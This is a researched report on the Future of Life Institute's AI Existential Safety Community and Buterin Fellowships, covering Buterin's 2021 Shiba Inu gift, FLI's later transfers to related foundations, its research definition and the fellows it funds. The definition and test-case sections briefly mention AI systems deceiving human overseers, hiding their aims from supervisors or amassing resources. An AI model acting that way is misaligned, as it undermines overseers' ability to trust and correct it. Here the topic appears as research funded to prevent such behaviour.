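# The Future of Life Institute's AI Existential Safety Community and Fellowships

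## The Future of Life Institute and the 2021 cryptocurrency gift

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies, including artificial intelligence, away from large-scale catastrophe. Its AI Existential Safety Community is a public list of academic researchers who work on preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. FLI also funds PhD students and postdocs in that field, mostly through fellowships named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In 2021, Buterin gave FLI a very large amount of a joke cryptocurrency called Shiba Inu (SHIB), which left the largely volunteer group with more than half a billion dollars.

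According to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, five people founded FLI in 2014: the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. All five still made up its board a decade later. FLI has always combined grants with advocacy. In FLI's *2022 Annual Report*, Tegmark and Aguirre date its work on AI policy to 2017 and describe lobbying over the European Union's AI Act, research grants, a podcast, a contest for visions of a good future and an annual award for people who reduced a great danger.

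Elon Musk provided the seed money for what the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page calls the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. Noda (2026), in *Vitalik's $1B SHIB Accident*, puts his contribution to that 2015 round at $10 million. Most of it cannot have passed through FLI's accounts that year, because the tax data in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show total revenue of only $2.1 million for 2015. FLI ran a second AI safety round in 2018, when its total spending was $3.0 million, the most in any year before the 2021 gift. Other early backers included Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, which gave $1.9 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $500,000. By 2020 FLI's revenue had fallen to $482,479.

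### From joke token to tax return

SHIB began as a parody of other cryptocurrencies. As McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?*, recount, a developer under the alias Ryoshi created it in August 2020 and said that he had given half of all the coins to Buterin. Buterin had not asked for them. The transfer was a marketing stunt: promoters could tell buyers that the best-known figure in Ethereum owned half the supply, and Ryoshi argued that the coin would thrive as long as Buterin did not sell. (Noda dates the transfer to May 2021, but by then Buterin was already giving coins away, so the earlier date is the more plausible.)

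The price then soared in the meme-coin boom of 2021, and the paper value of Buterin's unsolicited coins rose above $1 billion. On 12 May 2021 he moved more than 50 trillion SHIB, together with other joke tokens, to the India Covid Crypto Relief Fund. That gift was worth an estimated $1.2 billion, but the market for SHIB was thin, and news of the donation alone cut the price by a third. Kris Marszalek, who ran the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues that the fund would probably end up with far less in real dollars. Buterin gave another large block of SHIB to FLI, which faced the same difficulty because selling so many coins at once would drive down the price of those still unsold.

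That difficulty explains why three different figures circulate for the size of FLI's gift. The largest, $665,882,523, is a valuation. It is listed under non-cash contributions in FLI's 2021 tax return, which Intellispect's *Future of Life Institute* reproduces. The figures there do not identify the donor, but FLI calls Buterin its largest donor "by far", and no other known gift comes close to that size. Cash gifts that year came to about $4.6 million, most of it probably from the Musk Foundation, since Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022) reports that the foundation sent FLI $4 million. FLI's policy is to record gifts at fair value when it receives them, so $665.9 million is what the tokens were worth on paper when they arrived.

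The second figure, about $500 million, is what FLI made by selling the gift, according to both Buterin and Noda. FLI's filings are consistent with it. FLI reported a net loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021, which would leave $542 million of the gift's original value. It reported another $90.0 million loss on sales in 2022, which would leave $452 million if all of that loss came from the gift. Some of the 2022 loss may have come from ordinary investments, since it was a bad year for markets, so the amount FLI made plausibly lies between $452 million and $542 million.

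The smallest figure, $10–25 million, is what Buterin has said he expected FLI to get from the coins. FLI ended up with roughly twenty to fifty times that amount, which matters for how one reads his later complaints.

### What "unconditional" and "endowment" mean

FLI describes the gift as "unconditional" and says that part of it serves as an endowment. US accounting rules distinguish money that a donor has restricted to a purpose or period from money that the board may spend on anything within the charity's mission. At the end of 2021, FLI held net assets of $537.1 million and classed all of them as free of donor restrictions. Buterin's gift therefore did not oblige FLI to fund fellowships or AI research of any kind. FLI chose to fund the fellowships and name them after him.

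The word "endowment" applies more loosely. Strictly, an endowment is money that the donor requires a charity to preserve permanently, spending only the returns. The Future of Life Institute's audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 list no such funds. FLI says it covered the gap between its income and its spending that year with "funds functioning as an endowment", meaning a reserve that the board has chosen to draw on over time. The terms of the gift do not stop the board from spending the principal. FLI's later accounts show that it no longer holds the reserve itself.

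### Following the money

FLI's first public use of the gift was a grants programme. In the *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*, Gilgallon (2021) announced $25 million over several years for reducing existential risk, the risk of events that could kill everyone or permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential. The sum was under 4% of the gift's paper value, or about 5% of what FLI is thought to have raised by selling the cryptocurrency.

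The programme announced by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) covered work that lowers existential risk directly, such as aligning AI with human interests, as well as work on avoiding nuclear war, cooperation between states, and hopeful visions of the future that countries might share. FLI planned to fund projects through Shiba Inu Grants, paid in ordinary currency, and people through Buterin Fellowships. Its tentative list of fellowships ranged from high-school summer programmes and college internships to doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships. The first firm plan was to give computer science postdocs three years of funding at an institution of their choice.

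FLI soon gave much larger sums elsewhere. In 2021 it gave $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for charitable work supporting FLI's mission, $3.25 million to the Improve the News Foundation, and $120,000 to The Future Society for advocacy on the EU's AI Act. In 2022, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*, FLI granted $372.7 million to charitable organisations and lost $150.8 million on investments. Its net assets fell that year from $537.1 million to $11.6 million.

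| Year | Total spending ($m) | Grants to charities ($m) | Net assets at year end ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16.1 | 13.4 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 379.0 | 372.7 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 16.3 | 9.9 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 17.4 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 46.2 | 26.7 | 4.3 |

About half of the 2022 grants can be traced. The largest, $162,587,667, set up the Lightcone Foundation, which FLI calls a related organisation. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a database entry on FLI's grants, lists this payment under 2025, but Lightcone's first tax return, which Siviq reproduces, shows that it received exactly that amount from related organisations in 2022. Another $25,025,000 set up the Future of Life Foundation, also a related organisation, and Cause IQ records the same sum in that foundation's 2022 revenue. Three smaller grants on Kindora's list also fit 2022 when compared with the yearly counts and totals in Grantable's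 *Future of Life Institute*: $2.95 million to Improve the News, $1.1 million to a biodiversity project and $161,865 to the Good Ventures Foundation for an AI fellowship programme.

Those five grants add up to about $192 million. The remaining $181 million, more than seven times the size of the grants programme that FLI had announced a year earlier, has no named recipient in either database. Some of it may have gone to organisations abroad, whose names do not appear in the figures from FLI's 2024 return because foreign grants are listed only by region. That would be an innocent explanation, but it is a guess.

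FLI's annual report for 2022 omits the transfers to the two related foundations, which took almost all of FLI's assets out of its accounts. The report gives the cost of FLI's activities that year as $4.4 million and presents a selection of grants, the largest of which is the $1.1 million for biodiversity.

The Lightcone money remained under the control of FLI directors. In 2022 the foundation's board consisted of Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn, four of FLI's five directors. The foundation had no employees. In its first year it paid $10 million into a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, through which the donor recommends grants and the host charity makes them, and it ended the year with $147.7 million. FLI sent the foundation a further $6.5 million, apparently in 2023, which would be about two thirds of FLI's grants for that year.

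In 2025, Lightcone gave FLI $45,197,838 of the $45,234,659 it received in total contributions, according to FLI's auditors. All other donors together gave $36,821. Nearly all of FLI's contributions that year thus came from a foundation that its own directors had set up with FLI's money, although FLI writes that it "continually seeks to diversify its funding base" and counts more than 1,800 donations since its founding. The Bundestag's lobby register entry, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists the Lightcone payment as an unrestricted donation. Since Lightcone started with only FLI's money, most of the $45.2 million very probably came from Buterin's coins, unless the foundation has since found other large donors. FLI's audit doesn't include a figure for Lightcone's remaining funds.

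FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, about a hundred times its spending in 2020. Grants accounted for $26.7 million of that, up from $7.3 million in the *2024 FLI Audited Financials*. FLI also spent $5.0 million on staff and $5.8 million on media and outreach. The accounts list all grants to charities on a single line, so they do not show how much reached the Buterin Fellows.

### Buterin's criticism in 2026

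On 13 March 2026 Buterin, who no longer considered himself closely aligned with FLI, explained in a long post on X that his donation did not mean he agreed with the group's current political stance on AI. According to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires?*, FLI had pitched him a broad plan in 2021 for reducing existential risks from AI, biology, nuclear weapons and other sources, with an emphasis on peace and science, and he gave because that matched his own outlook. He now objects to large-scale political campaigning over AI. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* reports that he fears such campaigns could end in authoritarian outcomes, or in a global backlash, if governments and corporations fight for control of the technology.

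FLI's accounts support part of this. FLI spent about $660,000 on media and outreach in 2022, which was 15% of the $4.4 million it spent on its activities. By 2025 its media and outreach spending was almost nine times higher. In 2024 it also paid $277,827 in lobbying fees and $1.1 million to a communications firm, according to the tax data on Siviq. But FLI had already been working on AI policy for four years when Buterin made his gift, and its tax return for 2021 lists policy advocacy among its activities. It also still pursues the rest of the plan he describes, with 2024 grants that include university research into the consequences of nuclear war and a project to conserve biodiversity. FLI's advocacy has changed largely in scale, because the gift turned out to be far larger than Buterin had expected.

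He attached no conditions to the money in 2021, so his disagreement gives him no control over it. FLI states that he "has no formal or informal role in our decision-making". Tallinn is the only past donor who does have a role. He votes as one of the five directors, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. FLI also refuses money from governments, Big Tech and companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it names Musk's SpaceXAI among them.

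## What counts as AI existential safety, and who belongs to the Community

FLI's $25 million grants programme began with fellowships in AI research, so FLI needed a rule for which AI research to support. Its rule is much narrower than the usual meaning of "AI safety". The philosophy paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasts a broad conception of the field, preventing harm from AI systems in general, with definitions that prioritise catastrophic or existential harm. It cites, for example, researchers at UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI who defined safety research as work to make machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". That wording could still cover research on ordinary accidents, whereas FLI by default excludes work with no connection to existential catastrophe.

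The term "existential safety" is older than FLI's programme. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, asked which existential risks humanity might face from AI in the next century and how present-day technical research could address them. Krueger later joined the Community. The term has no single agreed meaning. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, use it to mean preventing AI from posing risks to humanity that matter morally at least as much as extinction. FLI's test is whether humanity would permanently lose most of its potential.

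### The definition

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) has two parts, which FLI has used since the start. The launch post, *Announcing the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety* (2021), gives both in almost the same words.

The first part covers research that analyses the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe and the types of research that could minimise the risk. A researcher might list technical problems and argue that solving them would make AI less dangerous. Arguing that an existing list is misguided also counts. So does specifying properties of AI systems that make a catastrophe much more or less likely, provided the researcher offers a way to measure them.

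The second part covers technical research that could, "if successful", help humanity reduce the risk to "extremely low levels". This sets a high bar for what the work might achieve but no minimum chance of success, which leaves room for speculative projects. FLI gives five kinds of example:

- interpretability and verification, meaning work to understand what goes on inside a model or to prove things about its behaviour;
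- giving AI systems objectives that do not reward dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving human overseers or amassing resources;
- mathematical formalisms for analysing advanced AI;
- protecting the integrity of advanced AI from cyberattacks;
- solving problems that research under the first part has identified as important, or building benchmarks for them.

FLI does not automatically count work on preventing harms short of existential catastrophe, such as racial discrimination by software that predicts reoffending, or work on making AI systems more competent in general. Either can qualify if researchers do it as part of "a coherent plan for generalizing and applying" it to minimise existential risk.

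### Four test cases

FLI uses self-driving car collisions as an example of a non-existential harm, so work on preventing them does not count as AI existential safety by default. The blog post *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) argues that humanity could still go extinct even if engineers made autonomous vehicles safe and solved most similar problems. FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships* page calls this kind of work valuable but outside the fellowship's scope.

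The "coherent plan" proviso could admit some robotics research. Jaime Fernández Fisac, a Community member at Princeton, focused on collision avoidance as a PhD student and later worked at the self-driving car company Waymo, according to his profile at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. His Safe Robotics Laboratory now studies rare road situations and, more broadly, how increasingly advanced AI systems can anticipate and prevent harm to people in settings such as dialogue. A proposal to extend a collision-avoidance method to far more capable systems might qualify, but reviewers would have to judge whether the applicant had a real plan or had only added a paragraph about extinction to a robotics project.

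FLI includes interpretability research in the second part of its definition, but only "to the extent that" it helps people analyse whether a system could cause an existential catastrophe in situations different from those it has already encountered. A tool for finding out whether a model would pursue different goals once it had more power fits well. It is not obvious that a tool for explaining why a model rejected a loan application qualifies, though the same technique might serve both purposes. Relevance is therefore a matter of degree, and the definition does not specify how much is enough.

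**A better image generator** would not qualify either, because FLI lists "improving generative modelling" as an example of a general gain in competence. FLI calls work on car safety valuable but does not say the same here. The proviso applies in principle, and an applicant could propose to generate strange scenes to test whether an AI system stays safe in unfamiliar conditions. The safety tests would then justify the grant, and image quality would matter only as far as the tests needed it.

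**A benchmark for deception** has the strongest claim of the four. FLI names deceiving human overseers as an existentially risky behaviour, and its definition covers measuring dangerous properties and building benchmarks for important problems. Reviewers would still need to ask what the benchmark measures. A test of whether a model hides its aims from its supervisors is much closer to FLI's concern than a test of how well it bluffs at poker.

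For the first fellowships, these judgements fell to an external review panel, according to Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI November 2021 Newsletter*.

### How the Community opened and how people join

FLI opened the Community in autumn 2021, most likely between 28 September and 18 October. On 28 September, Eryk (2021) wrote in *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* that the grants programme would launch "in the coming weeks" and did not mention the Community. On 18 October, the Future of Life Institute (2021) released a podcast episode in which its president, Max Tegmark, told listeners that the Community page already existed. Gilgallon (2021) then invited applications in *FLI October 2021 Newsletter*. FLI's website dates that newsletter 10 December, but it describes a 29 October deadline as still to come. The Community may have opened slightly earlier, since CHAI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement*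 (2021) advertised the fellowships on 23 September, five days before Eryk described the whole programme as forthcoming.

Daniel Filan, who worked on the grants, said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that students could easily find professors who worked on language processing or reinforcement learning, but not those who wanted to supervise research on existential safety. He said a public list was meant to help students find supervisors and help professors find each other.

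People can join the Community in three ways. Professors can apply as potential hosts for students and postdocs with FLI funding. Other researchers can apply to publicise their work, seek travel money and receive invitations to workshops. Anyone who wins a Buterin Fellowship becomes a member automatically.

FLI has made little public about how it chooses among applicants. On its application portal, it asks for AI researchers who want artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever develops it, to be safe and beneficial. It says it reviews applications three times a year and publishes the profiles of those it accepts. Each profile covers why the member cares about AI existential safety and which of their research interests relate to it. The clearest selection standard comes from Filan, who said in 2021 that FLI would feature professors it thought were interested in supervising such work and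 would "make good supervisors". On the portal, FLI sets no minimum publication record and does not explain who decides, how many applicants it rejects or whether members must meet the research definition.

The Community seems to follow the definition only loosely. FLI says the Community's mission motivates research in many disciplines, including economics and law. It also features guest posts by members "on the topics of their work," including one from February 2025 about AI in education and keeping children safe online. On its face, that topic falls under the exclusion for non-existential harms.

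### What members get

The largest benefit for professors is the chance of getting what FLI calls "free funding" for their students and postdocs. Tegmark advised prospective fellows to contact professors on the list and ask whether they would like "a free postdoc or a free grad student". But at least one member, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, asks prospective students on his Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) web page to fill in a form instead of emailing him. The benefit has lapsed for now because FLI took no fellowship applications in autumn 2026, although it still advertised the funding on its Community page in November.

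Members can also apply for travel support. Under the 2025 terms, they could receive up to $3,000 a year to visit another member or attend an event on AI existential safety, if they had no other travel funding. FLI promised to fund any trip that met these goals unless it would send too many people to the same event. It paid for economy flights and up to $75 a day for meals, excluding alcohol, and required a short report afterwards. FLI also invites members to meetings and runs an online community for them.

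### Who the members are

In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community* page listed 64 faculty members, including all 34 who were on an April 2024 copy of the page. "Faculty" is a loose label, since the newest name, added after the September 2026 list, is Fazl Barez, a senior researcher at Oxford who appeared among the non-faculty members in 2024.

FLI puts no geographical limits on its fellowships, but none of the faculty list an institution in Asia, Africa or Latin America. By listed institution, 36 work in the United States, 11 in Britain, seven in continental Europe, six in Canada and four in Australia. Carnegie Mellon and Oxford have four faculty each.

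The separate list of other researchers had 50 names in April 2024. The first part of this alphabetical list, from Aashiq Muhamed to Amir-Hossein Karimi, grew from eight names then to 12 in November 2026. If the rest grew at the same rate, the full list would now have about 75 names.

The best-known member is probably Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI and gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on AI in 2021. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT works on a problem he sums up in the Future of Life Institute's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell* profile as "you often get what you can measure". Designers give an AI system a simple, measurable goal that leaves out much of what people value, and the system pursues that goal to the detriment of the rest. He studies how machines can learn values from observation and what happens when they optimise an incomplete goal too hard.

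Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison studies how models behave on unfamiliar data. As the Future of Life Institute's *Sharon Li* profile explains, machine learning methods have commonly assumed that a system will face the same kind of data it trained on, which is rarely true in the real world. She wants systems to detect when they are uncertain and treat unknown situations with caution. Her work bears directly on FLI's interest in how a system will act outside familiar conditions, though most of its immediate uses are everyday ones rather than preventing extinction.

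Vincent Conitzer runs a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon on cooperation between AI agents. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Vincent Conitzer*, he worries that systems that each pursue only their own objectives could reach outcomes far worse for everyone than cooperation would, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He thinks designers may be able to avoid this because they can choose an agent's preferences and beliefs, and can build agents quite unlike human strategists.

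Other members come from outside computer science. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, also writes about the risks of emerging technology. Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, studies long-term risks from advanced AI and, according to her Future of Life Institute profile, the effects of present-day AI on human memory, decisions and autonomy. The faculty list also includes a visiting law professor and a lecturer at an astronomical observatory.

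Among the early-career members, Muhamed is a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon who works on interpretability, and Alan Chan works on the governance of AI agents. Su Hyeong Lee of the University of Chicago has a background in mathematics and machine learning. According to the Future of Life Institute's profile *Su Hyeong Lee*, Lee's main concern is that AI systems may acquire strategically important abilities before anyone understands them well enough to evaluate or control them.

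### What a listing does not show

Some of FLI's job details are out of date. FLI still lists Hadfield-Menell as an assistant professor, but he is now an associate professor. It places Krueger at Cambridge, but the opening speaker at *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders, introduced him as being from the University of Montreal. FLI lists Chan under Mila, a Montreal AI institute, but CAISH's *Membership Application*, an undated page from a Cambridge student group, lists him at GovAI, an AI governance research centre. A student looking for a supervisor should check each professor's own website.

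Membership does not make someone an FLI employee, although Tegmark, who runs FLI, is a member. It comes with no salary or research grant. Members have to apply for travel money, and a professor benefits from a fellowship only if a student or postdoc wins one and chooses to work with that professor.

Members also disagree about the danger itself. Kaylene Stocking, a Berkeley researcher, says in her Future of Life Institute (FLI) profile that she is unsure whether existential risk from AI will be a problem in her lifetime or even several lifetimes from now. Lucy Farnik, in her FLI profile, calls AI by far the most likely cause of human extinction in the near future. Neither of the questions that members answer is about FLI's policies. Alex Turner is listed at Google DeepMind. FLI considers DeepMind and certain other companies so harmful that it asks Buterin Fellows to pledge half their pay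 to charity if they soon go to work at one.

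## The fellowships and the people they have funded

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) awards Buterin Fellowships to individual researchers, with one fellowship for PhD students and another for postdocs. Applicants choose their own university and find a supervisor there, and FLI recommends using its Community page for the search.

### What fellows receive and what FLI asks of them

PhD fellows get tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, and a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada. They also get $10,000 for research expenses such as travel and computing, and invitations to events with other researchers. The fellowship depends on admission to a PhD programme, so the Future of Life Institute refunds shortlisted candidates' PhD application fees for up to five programmes.

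Postdocs get $80,000 a year and the same $10,000 for research. Under the 2022 terms, the money lasted three years, provided FLI found the fellow's progress satisfactory each year (Jones, 2022, *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*). *AI Existential Safety Fellowships*, a notice by mmfli on the EA Forum, repeated the three-year term for the round that closed in January 2024. By autumn 2026, FLI's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page no longer stated how long the fellowship lasts.

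FLI adjusts its payments to local conditions outside the three named countries. Only two Buterin Fellows are known to have started at universities or institutes in other countries, one in Switzerland and one in Germany.

*Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI*, a forum post by people connected with the fellowship, quotes the detailed rules. Every adviser of a PhD fellow must confirm that they will support work on AI existential safety, and a fellow who changes adviser needs a new confirmation. First-year students who are still rotating between laboratories need only one willing professor. A postdoc's mentor must commit in writing and make sure that the fellow has office space and a place in the local research community. Fellows send FLI a progress report of about one page every year.

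These rules protect students from supervisors who would rather they worked on something else. They also limit what FLI can fund, since a student with an unusual idea needs an established academic to back it.

When CHAI advertised the fellowships in September 2021, only people about to start a PhD could apply for the student award. FLI soon opened it to existing PhD students who had no other funding for AI existential safety research. These students have to explain how the fellowship would let them continue such research or switch to it, which should keep FLI from paying for work that would have gone ahead anyway.

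FLI runs the Buterin Fellowships in partnership with the Beneficial AI Foundation. FLI does not say on the fellowship pages what the foundation contributes, so it is possible that FLI does not cover the full cost.

### The class of 2022

FLI received almost 100 applications in its first round. An outside panel of 25 academics chose eight PhD students and one postdoc. Jones calls the reviewers "leading academics" but does not name them. The table lists the fellows' research topics as FLI announced them. It also lists the students whose costs FLI shared with Open Philanthropy.

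| Fellow | Institution in 2022 | Stated research topic | Shared with Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usman Anwar | Cambridge | Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, impact regularisers and distribution generalisation | Yes |
| Stephen Casper | MIT | Interpretable and robust AI | No |
| Xin Cynthia Chen | ETH Zurich | Safe reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Erik Jenner | UC Berkeley | Principled ways to align even very powerful AI with human values | Yes |
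| Johannes Treutlein | UC Berkeley | Objective robustness and learned optimisation | Yes |
| Alexander Pan | UC Berkeley | Alignment, adversarial robustness and anomaly detection | No |
| Erik Jones | UC Berkeley | Robustness of future machine learning systems | No |
| Zhijing Jin | Max Planck Institute | Language processing for social good, and its links with causality | Yes |
| Nisan Stiennon (postdoc) | UC Berkeley | Agent foundations | No |

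Many of these topics are about how a system behaves in unfamiliar conditions, which is also a recurring concern in FLI's research definition. Objective robustness, for example, concerns whether a system keeps pursuing the goal its designers intended when its surroundings change. Learned optimisation is the possibility that a trained model runs its own internal search for ways to reach a goal, perhaps one its designers never chose.

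Anwar mainly studies how an algorithm that is given an expert's goal can infer, from the expert's behaviour, the unstated rules the expert follows in pursuing it. Impact regularisers are penalties that discourage a system from changing its surroundings more than a task requires. Stiennon works on agent foundations, the more abstract, mathematical study of what it means for something to have goals and act on them.

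Jin's topic is the hardest to fit within the definition, because FLI does not automatically count work on ordinary social problems. She connects it to existential safety in her research summary. She uses causal inference, which separates causes from correlations, to make language models more robust and easier to explain, and she also works on aligning them with human values. The reviewers evidently accepted a fairly broad reading of existential safety, at least for a candidate who could make that connection.

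Jin is one of five students in Open Philanthropy's 2022 class of AI fellows whose funding it split equally with FLI. Open Philanthropy's page calls them Buterin "Postdoctoral" Fellows, but all five were PhD students. FLI also acknowledges the overlap in its profile *Xin Cynthia Chen*, which describes Chen as "Also an 'Open Philanthropy AI Fellow'".

Open Philanthropy looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in the long-term effects of AI. It chose the same five people as FLI, which is some evidence that FLI's panel picked well. The overlap also makes FLI's contribution harder to judge, because Open Philanthropy might have funded all five without FLI.

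### The classes since then

FLI chose more technical fellows in 2022 than in any year since. Its autumn 2026 pages list 17 technical PhD fellows, four postdocs and five fellows in a separate program on US-China relations.

| Class | Technical PhD fellows | Postdocs | US-China fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8: Anwar, Casper, Chen, Jenner, Jin, Jones, Pan, Treutlein | 1: Nisan Stiennon (UC Berkeley) | None |
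| 2023 | 2: Caspar Oesterheld (Carnegie Mellon), Kayo Yin (UC Berkeley) | 1: Peter S. Park (MIT) | None |
| 2024 | 2: Luke Bailey (Stanford), Angira Sharma (Oxford) | 2: Ekdeep Singh Lubana (no institution given), Nandi Schoots (Oxford) | None |
| 2025 | 2: Samyak Jain (UC Berkeley), Jared Moore (Stanford) | None | 3: Kayla Blomquist (Oxford), John Ferguson (Cambridge), Ruofei Wang (Southern Denmark) |
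| 2026 | 3: Yawen Duan (Oxford), Lisa Thiergart (Oxford), Joie Zhang (Washington) | None | 2: Oskar Galeev (Johns Hopkins), Kristy Loke (King's College London) |
| Total | 17 | 4 | 5 |

The table follows FLI's current lists, which differ from its announcements in one case. FLI's *2023 Annual Report* names Duan as one of three new PhD fellows that year, and an older copy of the PhD page listed him at Cambridge in the class of 2023. FLI now lists him at Oxford in the class of 2026. According to FLI's *Yawen Duan* profile, he has a master's degree from Cambridge and used to manage safety research at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. He may have postponed his doctorate and kept the award, but FLI has not explained the change. Adding up the classes as FLI announced them would count him twice.

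FLI lists no postdoctoral fellows after the two in its *2024 Annual Report*, though it advertised another postdoctoral round with a deadline of 5 January 2026. It may have found nobody suitable, the winners may have turned the money down, or FLI may have been slow to update its list, although it had already added the 2026 PhD fellows.

The 2023 postdoc, Peter Park, has a doctorate in mathematics from Harvard and studies what might happen if people hand their decisions to highly autonomous AI systems. According to his profile on the news site The Conversation, he is in the Tegmark Lab at MIT, so FLI was funding a researcher in its president's lab. Applicants choose their mentors, and the published eligibility rules do not forbid this arrangement. But FLI did not describe that year's selection in its annual report, so outsiders cannot tell whether Tegmark had any part in it.

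Later fellows have worked on a wider range of problems than the first class. Sharma studies the gap between how designers intend an AI system to behave and how it actually behaves, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Angira Sharma* profile. Zhang, then a Princeton undergraduate, wrote on her website that she was interested in the new dangers that arise when several language-model systems interact.

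The other two members of the 2026 class were already well into their careers. According to the profile *Lisa Thiergart* from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Thiergart set up a technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later founded a project on protecting AI data centres from attacks by nation states. Duan works on monitoring advanced AI systems and on safety requirements that outsiders could verify. Both have moved closer to policy than most of the 2022 fellows were, though FLI's definition allows for this, since it mentions cyberattacks and ways of measuring dangerous properties.

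The fellows resemble the Community geographically. Six of the 17 technical PhD fellows are listed at Berkeley and three at Oxford. Nobody on any of the three lists is at an institution in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

Other funders now support larger groups. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports that the foundation chose 14 people from 240 applications for its fellowship on cooperation among AI systems. That one class is nearly as large as all five of FLI's technical PhD classes combined. FLI's annual reports do not give application figures for its later rounds, so it is unclear whether its classes are small because it lacked good applicants or because it decided to spend less.

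### What the fellowships cost

FLI does not publish the cost of the fellowships separately, but its terms allow a rough estimate. Five years of stipend and research money for a PhD fellow come to 5 × ($40,000 + $10,000), or $250,000. Three years for a postdoc come to 3 × ($80,000 + $10,000), or $270,000. There are 22 PhD fellows on the lists, counting the five US-China fellows, and four postdocs:

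(22 × $250,000) + (4 × $270,000) = $6.58 million.

FLI has therefore promised at most about $6.6 million to everyone listed, not counting tuition, fees and any extensions. The actual figure is probably lower.

The estimate treats the $10,000 as an annual sum. CHAI described it that way in 2021, but FLI's current wording could also mean a single payment, which would reduce the total to $5.6 million. The estimate also assumes that FLI paid the full cost of the five students whose funding it shared with Open Philanthropy. Subtracting half their cost ($625,000) from the original estimate gives just under $6.0 million.

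It also assumes that every fellow receives the maximum for the full term. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* notice gives the stipend as "up to" $40,000, and some fellows will finish early. Jin appears on FLI's list as an assistant professor less than five years after her award.

Tuition has the opposite effect, but it varies too much between universities to estimate from FLI's terms. As a rough check, Open Philanthropy expected to spend $1.84 million on its eleven fellows, including tuition. If that includes only its half of the funding for the five it shared with FLI, it was paying for the equivalent of eight and a half fellowships at about $216,000 each. But some of those students were partway through their degrees and would have needed less than five years of support.

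Without tuition, the fellowships total $6.6 million, about a quarter of the $25 million programme that FLI announced in 2021. The Buterin Fellowships account for $5.3 million of that total, or roughly a fifth of the programme. Even if tuition doubled the cost of every fellowship, the total would be about $13 million, just over half of the programme.

The fellowships have also been a small part of FLI's grantmaking. Excluding tuition, five classes together cost less than FLI spent on its grantmaking programme in either 2023 ($9.9 million) or 2024 ($8.4 million). In 2023 it gave $1.86 million to a single safety research group, FAR AI, enough for about seven PhD fellowships, again excluding tuition.

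### The US-China fellowship

FLI added a PhD fellowship on US-China AI governance in 2024, which it announced on 9 September, according to the archive page Future of Life Institute's *People group*. Its fellows get the same tuition, stipend, research money and fee refunds as technical PhD fellows, but FLI does not mention the Beneficial AI Foundation as a partner or require the employment pledge.

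One of the two research priorities on the Future of Life Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* page is how global governance could reduce the risks of competition between the two countries, especially a race in which each cuts corners on safety to deploy advanced AI first. A student might look for lessons in how great powers have cooperated over other technologies. FLI cites a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding, which found that contacts between scientists strongly influenced whether the United States shared nuclear safety technology with its rivals. It also cites Vaynman and Volpe (2023), who argue that arms control for military AI may be unlikely because inspectors would struggle to tell military systems from civilian ones.

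The other priority is to study how much the two countries already work together on AI governance, and which areas or institutions would benefit from closer contact. A student could compare how each government manages AI risk and look for differences that might obstruct an agreement. Another could ask whether a treaty, a technical standard or an informal norm would suit the two countries best, or what third countries could do.

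FLI chose three fellows for 2025 and two for 2026. Ruofei Wang planned to study the governance of military AI between the US and China, according to Wang's FLI profile. Kristy Loke works on China's AI innovation and governance, and wrote a report with Ding on promising topics for US-China dialogues. Ferguson is at Cambridge and Galeev is at Johns Hopkins. None of the five fellows is at a Chinese university, which is a limitation for a programme about cooperation with China, though Loke has been affiliated with Concordia AI in Beijing.

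Blomquist, a former US diplomat in China, studies the social, political and bureaucratic forces behind the competition, according to her Future of Life Institute (FLI) profile. She co-founded the Oxford China Policy Lab, to which FLI gave $252,000 in 2023. She is doing her doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute, where a project named after the fellowship began in October 2025. The project page does not name the researcher, but Blomquist is the only US-China fellow FLI lists at Oxford, so the project is almost certainly hers.

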